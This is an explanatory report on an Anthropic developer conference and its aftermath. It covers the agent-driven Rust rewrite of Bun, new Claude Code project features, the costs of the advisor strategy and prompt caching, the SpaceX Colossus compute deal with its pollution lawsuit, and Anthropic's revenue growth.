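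At the time of the conference, the rewrite of Bun in Rust was still an experiment that might not ship. It has since replaced the old version inside Claude Code. The old code had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner spent about three hours preparing with Claude before it wrote any code. In an account quoted by Willison (2026) in a July post, Sumner described spending most of the next 11 days watching the agents' output for bugs. When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

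The new version of Bun has been part of Claude Code since 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison later examined a copy of Claude Code and found it contained a newer version of Bun than the latest public release. Sumner (2026) disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so customers at the conference couldn't have repeated it with the models on sale to them.

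### Claude Code after the conference

Sumner had to manage many agents at once, and Anthropic has since given part of that work to Claude. On 17 September, the company released a new form of projects in Claude Code. The user gives the project a goal, and Claude divides the work among parallel sessions, called threads, and reviews the results.

Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants to retire an old part of its programming interface, which its website and mobile app still use. Claude starts one thread for each repository. The threads change the code, run the tests and open pull requests, and Claude then tells the user which to merge first. Each thread works on its own copy of the code, so two threads can still make incompatible changes that then need reconciling. The threads also share a memory, which can include details such as a new release date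 or which colleague to consult before changing the billing system.

At first, the new projects were available only in beta, to selected Pro and Max subscribers who had no existing projects. Others on those plans could join a waitlist, and Team and Enterprise customers were to get access later.

Routines are now called scheduled tasks, though parts of the product still use the old name. *Automate work with routines*, Anthropic's documentation at the time of the conference, described them as a research preview, and the current version still does. New runs on Anthropic's servers normally start in auto mode. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

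By the middle of the year, Claude Tag, which lets employees give Claude jobs in Slack, was landing 65% of the product engineering pull requests on Anthropic's Claude Code team, according to Willison's notes on a talk by the team. People still reviewed critical changes by hand but increasingly relied on automated review for less central parts of the product.

### Mercado Libre's 90% aim

In the keynote, Wu presented Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace with 23,000 engineers, as a company that ran on Claude Code. Claude had reviewed more than 500,000 pull requests there with human oversight and helped modernize more than 9,000 applications. Willison wrote in his notes from the room that "they" were aiming for "90% autonomous coding by Q3 this year".

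The aim was Mercado Libre's alone. Willison had just named both Mercado Libre and Shopify, and *Was bringt Code w/ Claude 2026 für Entwicklerteams?*, on the German site Dr. Web, attributed the aim to both. jc-aiwiki's notes on the San Francisco keynote and the London transcript both connect it to Oscar Mullin, one of Mercado Libre's technology leaders, though they misspell the name. QCon SF's *Speaker*, an older conference page, lists Mullin as a senior technical director in charge of core platform services. The keynote also covered Shopify, where engineers, product managers, designers and data scientists used Claude Code, and the company's director of applied AI called the speed "just crazy".

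In London, Wu described the aim as 90% autonomous coding "in a fully agent-driven PR loop", which suggests that agents would write, test and revise most changes. Wu didn't say what the 90% would measure. It could be the share of code that AI writes, the share of pull requests that agents open or the share of changes that need no correction.

These measures can give very different results. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote all of Cherny's code and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. By that measure, a 90% target would have been unambitious. At Spotify, most pull requests come from a developer working alongside an agent, according to the company's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. A company could count all of these pull requests toward its target, or exclude them all because a person took part. If Mercado Libre meant changes made without a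 programmer's involvement, its aim was much more ambitious.

The third quarter ended on 30 September, and it is unclear whether Mercado Libre met the goal. Anyone claiming that it did would need to specify what the company had counted.

### The developers' fears for their jobs

Programmers have reason to worry when their company expects agents to do 90% of its coding. Many developers came to San Francisco partly to find out how close their jobs were to disappearing, according to Semafor's *Developers worry about job loss at Anthropic's conference* (2026). Recent layoffs that people linked to AI had left many of those Semafor spoke to more afraid than enthusiastic. One developer was encouraging a son who had just started a computer science degree to study philosophy too, in case computer science didn't work out.

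Semafor also reported a more hopeful view, that the tools would let developers build more complex systems, much as spreadsheets had led to a boom in accounting. Wu made a similar argument in the keynote, pointing out that managers at Mercado Libre who hadn't written code in years were doing so again. That helps the managers, but it also means more people can do some of programmers' work.

Whether the comparison with accountants holds depends on how much more software people want. Anthropic said its engineers' output of pull requests had risen by 200%, or tripled. A company that needs 300 pull requests a month needs 30 engineers if each produces ten, but only ten engineers if each produces 30. To keep all 30 busy, it would need a use for 900 pull requests. Pull requests vary in size and value, so the real drop in engineers needed could be much smaller.

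Anthropic's engineering staff grew substantially while their output rose, which fits the hopeful case, but few employers were growing as fast. Spotify reported a 76% increase in the frequency of pull requests, which shows that its developers were producing more changes but not whether it needed more developers.

The layoffs are weak evidence for the opposite case. Coinbase announced in the week of the conference that it was cutting 14% of its staff, but a cryptocurrency exchange may have had reasons unrelated to AI. Even an accurate count of layoffs caused by AI would leave out jobs that companies never advertised, which may matter more than the layoffs to a student several years from graduating.

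In January, Fortune reported a much shorter timetable from Dario Amodei, who predicted that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. By December, that period was almost over. AI had taken over nearly all the typing at Anthropic well before then, but Sumner was still deciding what belonged in Bun, and the Claude Code team was still checking its most important changes by hand in the middle of the year. Those jobs require experience, which new programmers have usually gained by fixing the kind of small bugs that robobun now picks up first.

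## The cost of running Claude

Part of the conference was about reducing the cost of agents that run overnight. In the keynote, Lesse and Jiang presented the advisor strategy, in which a cheap model does the work and calls an expensive one for help at the hard points. Later in the day, Mario Rodriguez of GitHub and Brad Abrams of Anthropic also covered it, along with prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. According to Anthropic's *Caching, harnesses, and advisors* (2026), the page for their session, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot brings Claude to millions of developers, so small savings add up.

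### The advisor strategy

To use Anthropic's advisor tool, the developer chooses an executor, usually the mid-sized Sonnet or the smaller Haiku, and an advisor such as Opus. The executor does the whole job and calls the advisor as it would any other tool. The smaller model therefore directs the work, whereas a lead agent is often the larger model. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains that the platform sends the advisor the entire conversation so far, including the developer's instructions and every tool result, so the executor doesn't write a question. The advisor returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor continues.

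Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages. Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone, or about eight more problems, and cost 11.9% less per task. Some of the saving may have come from other differences between the two runs. Sonnet alone could reason at length before answering, which uses output tokens, while the run with the advisor had this turned off and a special prompt added.

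The comparison is cleaner on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because Anthropic turned reasoning off in every run and left out the special prompt. The pair again scored higher than Sonnet alone and cost less.

Haiku gained the most from an Opus advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 41.2% with the advisor and 19.7% without it. Its score with the advisor was still 29% below that of Sonnet alone, but each task cost 85% less than with Sonnet, so each correct answer cost about a fifth as much. Nearly six in ten of Haiku's answers were still wrong, so the savings are worthwhile only for users who can identify the wrong answers inexpensively.

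Abrams told the audience that the method gets "close to opus level intelligence at much lower prices", InfoQ reported. Comparisons with Sonnet and Haiku can't show whether the method comes that close to Opus at a much lower price. Anthropic advises developers to also test Opus alone on their own tasks.

The keynote also cited a customer, Eve, which got "frontier model quality at 5x lower cost", according to Willison. He didn't note which models Eve compared or how it measured quality. At the time, Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.7, so using Haiku alone for the same number of tokens would have cut the cost exactly fivefold, and any consultation with Opus would have made the saving smaller. Eve must also have saved money in some other way, perhaps by finishing in fewer steps, or started from a more expensive setup.

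Prices have since fallen. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 at twice as much. A job of 20 model calls, averaging 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, would cost $1.40 with Sonnet alone and $2.80 with Opus alone.

If Sonnet consults Opus twice, once at 20,000 tokens into the conversation and again at 50,000, Opus reads 70,000 tokens in all and writes about 1,600 each time, including its reasoning. This adds 34 cents, bringing the total to $1.74, which is 38% less than Opus alone but 25% more than Sonnet alone. For the pair to cost less than Sonnet alone, as it did in Anthropic's tests, the advice has to shorten the job by about a quarter.

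Abrams credited the low cost to the advisor's short replies. In this example, however, four-fifths of the 34 cents pays for what Opus reads.

### When the small model doesn't ask

The less capable model, the executor, determines when to call the advisor, and it may not detect that it needs help. Anthropic found that executors call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks in particular. When Anthropic added a reminder for Haiku 4.5 executors that had not yet called the advisor, the share of tasks they passed rose by about seven percentage points.

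Consulting the advisor too early can also do harm. On jobs where the executor would normally have asked at its seventh step or later, a reminder at the second step was associated with a drop of three to four points. The advisor had little information at that point, and the early consultation could replace a better-timed one.

Stricter rules have a similar drawback. Telling Haiku to consult the advisor before its first change to any file raised its score on a coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web research test by about four.

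The advisor has no tools, so even a well-timed consultation can miss a fault in a file the executor never opened. Developers may also struggle to find out why some advice failed, because Opus 5.5 returns its advice encrypted and only the executor receives it as text. Anthropic considers the method a poor fit for single questions, which need no plan, and for work where every step needs the stronger model.

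GitHub has a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the small model's judgment. Rodriguez described a critic, nicknamed Rubber Duck, that reviews the work at fixed points: after planning, after a complex implementation, and after the agent has written tests but before it runs them.

### Why caching saves so much

Most of the text a harness sends with each call was also in the previous call. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, uses the example of an agent that decides car insurance claims for a fictional company. The agent's instructions and tool definitions total 13,027 tokens. Running on Opus 5, it decided ten test claims correctly in 36 calls, for $2.91. About $2.34 of that went to sending the same 13,027 tokens 36 times.

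With prompt caching, Anthropic stores the result of processing the repeated text. On most models, storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read costs a tenth of the normal price. If the insurance agent stored its instructions on the first call and read them from the cache on the other 35, the instructions would cost 31 cents in total, and the average claim would cost about nine cents instead of 29.

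By default the stored copy lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no extra charge. The five minutes start when a request begins, so if the model takes four minutes to write its answer, the next request has to begin within about a minute of the answer ending. Developers can keep a copy for an hour by paying twice the input price to store it. Managed Agents always use caching.

*Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) explains that the stored copy is the model's internal state after processing the text, not the text itself. The state at each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if one token near the start changes, the stored state for everything after it no longer applies.

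If a 50,000-token prompt has the current time in its first line, Anthropic has to process the whole prompt again on the next call because the time has changed. If the time were in the last line, nearly all of the prompt could come from the cache. Anthropic places tool definitions before the system prompt and the conversation, so adding a tool in the middle of a job can invalidate the entire cached prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code avoids some of this reprocessing by putting text that rarely changes first and by adding the instructions for its planning mode to the conversation instead of the system prompt.

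### GitHub's 94%

Rodriguez said that GitHub aims to read more than 94% of its input from the cache, and that a drop to 70% usually means a bug in how it assembles prompts. The prices in the June version of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* show what such a bug would cost. If GitHub stores all the input that it doesn't read from the cache, its average input token costs this share of the normal price:

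- At 94%: 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 1.25 = 0.169
- At 70%: 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 1.25 = 0.445

The bug would multiply the input bill by 2.6. The increase would be proportionally larger on newer models, because Anthropic has cut the price of reading cached input to a twentieth of the input price on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

| Model | Normal price per million input tokens | Average at 94% | Average at 70% | Increase |
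|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $0.85 | $2.23 | 2.6 times |
| Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.49 | $1.64 | 3.4 times |
| Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.79 | $3.14 | 4.0 times |

"Just 1% efficiency means millions overall," Rodriguez said, comparing the work to high-frequency trading. At the May prices, a fall from 94% to 93% would raise input costs by nearly 7%.

The target seems realistic. In June, Caldwell and U put Copilot's cache hit rate on Anthropic models at around 94%. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users and more than 27 models. In the average turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one user message, about 545,000 of 583,000 input tokens came from the cache, which is also about 94%.

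Rodriguez listed three causes of cache failure, but InfoQ's report doesn't name them. The two later accounts of Copilot describe several:

- The user pauses for so long that the stored copy expires. Liu and colleagues found that the hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache, averaged 90% within a turn but only 55% from one turn to the next.
- Someone switches to another model, which can't use the first one's stored state. The rate then fell to 8%.
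- The harness shortens a long conversation to fit the context window, a step called compaction. This happened in only 7.8% of sessions, but those were long ones, and it affected 44% of all tokens.
- The user changes how much the model reasons in the middle of a session.

GitHub limits the damage by marking four points in each prompt and having Anthropic store a copy of everything up to each one. One point is at the end of the tool definitions, one is at the end of the system prompt, and the other two move forward with the latest messages. If the newest copy can't be used, GitHub can usually fall back on the one before it and lose only one exchange. Copilot also leaves most tool definitions out of the prompt until the model searches for them. This cut the median user's token use over a session by about 18%.

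Low rates don't always indicate a bug, since users who take long breaks between messages lower the rate however well a team assembles its prompts. Shortening a prompt can also save money even if the rate falls. At the May prices, a 100,000-token prompt read 94% from the cache costs as much as 16,900 ordinary tokens. If the harness cuts the prompt to 30,000 tokens and the rate falls to 70%, it costs as much as 13,350. Lehrburger therefore recommends measuring the cost of a finished task.

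### Combining the two

Caching makes the advisor less attractive. It cuts the cost of everything the executor rereads, but the advisor reads the conversation at the full price unless the developer turns on caching for it too, which Anthropic recommends only from about three consultations. The 20-call job from the earlier example would cost:

| Setup | No caching | Working model reads 94% of its input from the cache |
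|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $2.80 | $0.69 |
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | $1.40 | $0.35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5 as advisor | $1.74 | $0.69 |
| Haiku 5.5 alone | $0.07 | $0.02 |
| Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5 as advisor | $0.41 | $0.36 |

With good caching, Sonnet with an Opus advisor costs as much as Opus alone, and this would have been roughly true at the May prices too. The pair still saves money if the advice shortens the work or if Opus advises on a shorter conversation. Haiku 5.5 is so cheap for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens that its advisor accounts for nearly the whole bill, but the two together still cost about half as much as Opus alone if Haiku can do the job in the same number of steps.

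A developer who hasn't set up caching should probably start there, since it doesn't make the model less capable. Lehrburger's guide puts caching first among its ways to save money and choosing a cheaper model last.

### Budgets that ran out early

The choice of model still greatly affects the total cost. Guillermo Rauch told the conference that Opus accounted for twenty-odd percent of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, which gives developers access to models from several companies, but more than 70% of the spending. If Opus's share of tokens was 25%, an Opus token cost about seven times as much as the average token from the other models. Moving a quarter of the Opus work to those models would then cut total spending by about 15%, if they used the same number of tokens.

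Customers may have kept Opus for work that the cheaper models got wrong, so Rauch's figures don't show that spending on it was wasteful. Better models can also lead people to spend more. Spending on credits for v0, Vercel's tool for building apps, had doubled since Anthropic's latest upgrade.

ServiceNow, Uber and other companies reported using up their full token budgets in the first months of the year, according to InfoQ. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to charge enterprise customers for usage instead of only a flat fee, and GitHub had moved Copilot to usage-based billing by June.

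A yearly budget that runs out at the end of April covers only a third of what the company needs at that pace. Fixing a caching bug like the one Rodriguez described would cut input costs by 62%, but the budget would still run out before December. Caldwell and U found that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task, so the company's needs may also grow during the year.

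## Higher usage limits and the SpaceX data center deal

In the months before the conference, Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, so even customers with money to spend could run short of Claude. The company lowered Claude Code's five-hour limit at peak hours, and complaints about limits and outages increased, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* notes that some users moved work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

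### What the new limits allowed

Anthropic made three changes on 6 May:

- It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limit on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
- It stopped lowering that limit at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.
- It raised the API limits for Opus models.

Subscribers also have a weekly limit, which Anthropic introduced in August 2025 and did not include among the changes. They can keep working only while they are under both limits, so doubling one of them helped some people much more than others. Suppose a plan allows 100 units of work a week and, before 6 May, allowed 10 units in five hours:

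| User | Work they want to do | With a limit of 10 | With a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 units each evening, five days a week | Finishes everything | No difference |
| Occasional but intensive | 18 units in one afternoon, twice a week | Has to stop and wait both times | Finishes both jobs without a break |
| Heavy | As much as possible in two five-hour periods a day | Reaches the weekly limit after 5 days | Reaches the weekly limit after 2.5 days |

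The heavy user gets the same 100 units as before, but sooner. People who work in bursts gain the most, especially if they work at peak hours. If Anthropic had been cutting their limit from 10 units to 7 at those hours, their peak-hour limit nearly tripled.

Anthropic sorts API customers into tiers, mainly by how much they have paid, with separate limits for each tier. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* gives the old and new limits for Opus:

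| Tier | Input tokens per minute | Increase | Output tokens per minute | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 → 500,000 | 16.7 times | 8,000 → 80,000 | 10 times |
| 2 | 450,000 → 2,000,000 | 4.4 times | 90,000 → 200,000 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 800,000 → 5,000,000 | 6.3 times | 160,000 → 400,000 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2,000,000 → 10,000,000 | 5 times | 400,000 → 800,000 | 2 times |

The smallest customers gained the most. On tier 1, a single call with 50,000 tokens of new text used to exceed the per-minute limit, and now a developer could make ten such calls a minute. Output limits rose less, which matters less for most agents because they read far more than they write. But a large customer whose agents produce many long documents at once might still get only twice as much done.

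### Colossus 1 and the other suppliers

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, gained it by acquiring his AI company, xAI, early in 2026. Anthropic agreed to use all of the data center's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic expected to have access within a month.

Dario Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). But the limits rose immediately, before Anthropic had all the new capacity. Anthropic also credited the other recent computing agreements listed in its post. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* dates the Amazon and Broadcom agreements to April, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*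 describes an earlier one with Google.

| Partner | Announced | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | May 2026 | More than 0.3 gigawatts, within a month |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud service |
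| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion investment in US data centers |
| Google | October 2025 | Up to one million chips and more than 1 gigawatt, by the end of 2026 |

Colossus 1 was about 6% as large as the Amazon agreement, but it was already running. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but it grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, so it could not wait for data centers opening in 2027.

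### Why SpaceX had a data center to spare

Musk's explanation was that SpaceX had already moved training of its own model, Grok, to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had also had trouble using Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, lists the problems as delays in the connection to two other sites more than ten miles away, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX's press release, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl's First Memphis Data Center*, lists Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 chips.

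Mixed chips are a particular problem in training, when thousands of them work on the same model and regularly have to exchange results. If a step takes one second on the new chips and two on the old ones, and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the new chips are idle half the time. Answering customers' requests is easier to divide, because each request needs only a small group of chips, so old and new groups can run at different speeds. Colossus 1 could therefore be awkward for training Grok and still useful to Anthropic, which planned to use it for subscribers.

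SpaceX also had a financial motive, because it was about to sell shares to the public and a large paying customer would help the sale. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing capacity to the two companies.

Musk had been one of Anthropic's harshest critics. In February, he wrote that Claude hated several groups, including white people and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In May, he said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was "impressed" by what they did to make Claude good for humanity. Those meetings may have changed his mind, but the deal also gave him a reason to praise the company. He was also in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, according to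 Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Musk added that SpaceX could take the computing back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. The companies later disclosed that, after an initial period, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would not have to show harm.

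Anthropic also announced that it had "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX to develop several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, but the companies gave no date or price. Solar panels would power the data centers. Cooling would be difficult because equipment in a vacuum can only lose heat by radiating it. At 27°C, a square meter of surface radiates at most about 460 watts, so a one-gigawatt data center would need more than two square kilometers of radiating surface. SpaceX had an interest in promoting the idea to investors because it launches rockets. The idea had no effect on customers' usage limits in 2026.

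### Gas turbines and air pollution

Willison's main objection to the deal was Colossus 1's environmental record. Its electricity came from gas turbines that the company had classified as temporary, and at first they ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls. Andy Masley, a writer who usually argues that critics exaggerate the harm from data centers, commented, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center".

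The site had as many as 35 turbines. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. TIME's *‘We Are the Last of the Forgotten’* (Chow, 2025) reported data that tied the data center to surges in pollution in a historically Black part of Memphis. Willison also mentioned credible reports of more hospital admissions.

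It is harder to say how much illness the turbines caused. In Democracy Now!'s *Colossus Failure*, KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution said the area's children had Tennessee's highest rate of emergency visits for respiratory problems. That makes extra pollution there more worrying, but the rate alone doesn't show how much the turbines contributed compared with other sources, such as the airport.

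The main court case is about Colossus 2, the newer data center. On 14 April, three weeks before the conference, the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over the power plant that supplies it from just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Anthropic became a customer of Colossus 2 later in May, so the case now affects Anthropic's computing too.

The complaint counted at least 27 turbines without air permits. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July there were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. A nearby resident told Gaffney that the noise kept the family's children awake at night. The NAACP has estimated that each year the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The complaint's estimates were lower, about 1,700 and 19 tons,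 probably because the plant was smaller then.

Three parties have defended the turbines:

- Mississippi's environmental regulator decided that they needed no air permits because they were temporary and sat on trailers. It allowed them to run for up to 12 months, then gave some of them five more because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).
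- xAI argued that the turbines were "mobile sources", which are exempt, and that the NAACP had no right to sue.
- The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, since the military uses Grok.

The regulator's argument was weak even before the court ruled. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had taken the opposite position on mobile turbines in January.

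Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes the second ruling, in which Brown found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. That ruling removed one of xAI's main defenses, but Brown had not yet decided whether the company broke the law or whether to stop the turbines while the case continued. The government asked for permission to appeal on 30 November, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

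An order to turn off the turbines could leave Colossus 2 short of power. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, but the replacement could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

In its May announcement, Anthropic repeated a promise to cover any increase in US consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. The promise does not address air pollution. In November, the campaign group Climate Power argued that Anthropic's own gas projects had given it a larger pollution footprint than SpaceX's. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) relies on the group's own tracker and on reports that Anthropic was putting $3.4 billion into more gas infrastructure.

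### From $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month

Neither company gave a price on 6 May. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced that it would also use newer chips in Colossus 2. SpaceX published the price the same day in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the later filings from both companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) adds the figure that Reuters reported in September:

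| Disclosed in 2026 | Price | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in May and June | 90 days' notice |
| 12 June, SpaceX's final prospectus | The same | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| September, Reuters on Anthropic's confidential filing | Up to $84.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| 26 October, Anthropic's public filing | Up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

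The June terms covered about 325,000 chips. At $1.25 billion a month, each one cost Anthropic about $3,850 a month, or $5.27 an hour, used or not. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity under the October terms by December.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum. If either side gave notice as soon as possible, the agreements would end by about June 2027. Anthropic would pay $21.7 billion for both at the full rate from December through that June, and even with earlier payments, the total would be far below the maximum. By contrast, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable, so it has to pay even if it doesn't use all the capacity.

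Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX also cited the exit clause in arguing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not need to publish the contracts. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX replied that it could easily rent the chips to someone else. By the third quarter, however, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue.

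According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts that circulated on X in November, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would willingly take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. A week later, he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, more than 30 times the size of Colossus 1. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic had announced no such agreement. SpaceX's end-of-October target for all its data centers was only about 2.2 gigawatts, and Musk benefits if investors expect demand to grow.

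### The price of computing at short notice

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Hindustan Times reported that short-term computing purchases had put pressure on its finances. Demand had again exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term agreements.

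Much of that money may have gone to SpaceX. SpaceX's largest customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term computing. The match could be a coincidence, since Anthropic may have counted the SpaceX agreements differently. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests, without proof, that expired SpaceX discounts raised Anthropic's costs, which fits the reduced fee in May and June.

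Besides computing, the loss may reflect a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which Anthropic included in its results for the quarter. If the company counted the charge as an operating expense, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without it.

Booking far more capacity in advance would also carry a risk, because Anthropic could end up paying for chips it didn't need. Suppose it could book a chip for a year at $3 an hour or rent it when needed at $6. Booking would be cheaper only if Anthropic needed the chip more than half the time. Growth was hard to predict in early 2026, so the right to leave the SpaceX agreements within months could be worth a higher monthly bill.

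## What Dario and Daniela Amodei said about growth and plans

Anthropic ran short of chips in early 2026 because demand for Claude grew much faster than the company had planned. Dario Amodei said how much faster in the afternoon talk with Daniela Amodei and Vora. The recording is on Anthropic's site as *A conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei*. The two founders also discussed teams of agents, the company's relationship with developers and its caution about Mythos.

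### Growth of 80-fold, annualized

Anthropic had planned for anything from slight growth to tenfold growth over the year. In the first quarter, its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80x, Amodei said in *Dario Amodei on company growth*, an excerpt from the talk. He called this "just crazy" and hoped for "a mere 10x" in the future.

Annualized growth is what a company would achieve in a year if it repeated one quarter's growth for four quarters. The fourth root of 80 is about 3, so Anthropic had roughly tripled in three months. Dario Amodei gave the same calculation to the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying that revenue had grown more than threefold in the quarter and that three to the fourth power is about 80.

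Anthropic's run rate fits this. A run rate is revenue over a short recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a year. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. It therefore more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April.

Some reports got the figure wrong. Digital Today reported that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold from a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so 80-fold growth would put revenue a year earlier at about $59 million. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* gives revenue of $386 million for 2024, which already averages more than that per quarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) correctly called the growth annualized, but the article's headline,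 *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, left that out. Growing 80-fold in one quarter would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion by April.

Vora had said in the morning keynote that API traffic was 17 times what it had been a year earlier, according to jc-aiwiki. That is about a doubling every quarter. The figure doesn't show how much more customers were paying.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI argued internally that the $30 billion figure was about $8 billion too high because Anthropic included Amazon's and Google's share of sales made through their cloud services. Even if OpenAI was right, the growth rate would change only if those sales had grown at a different rate from Anthropic's other sales.

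### From 144% to 47%

Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, so its quarterly revenue is now known. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the second- and third-quarter figures:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | About 130% | About 28-fold |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | About 35-fold |
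| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | About 5-fold |

The 130% is an estimate. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025. Roughly $2.6 billion of that came in the first nine months, which leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter.

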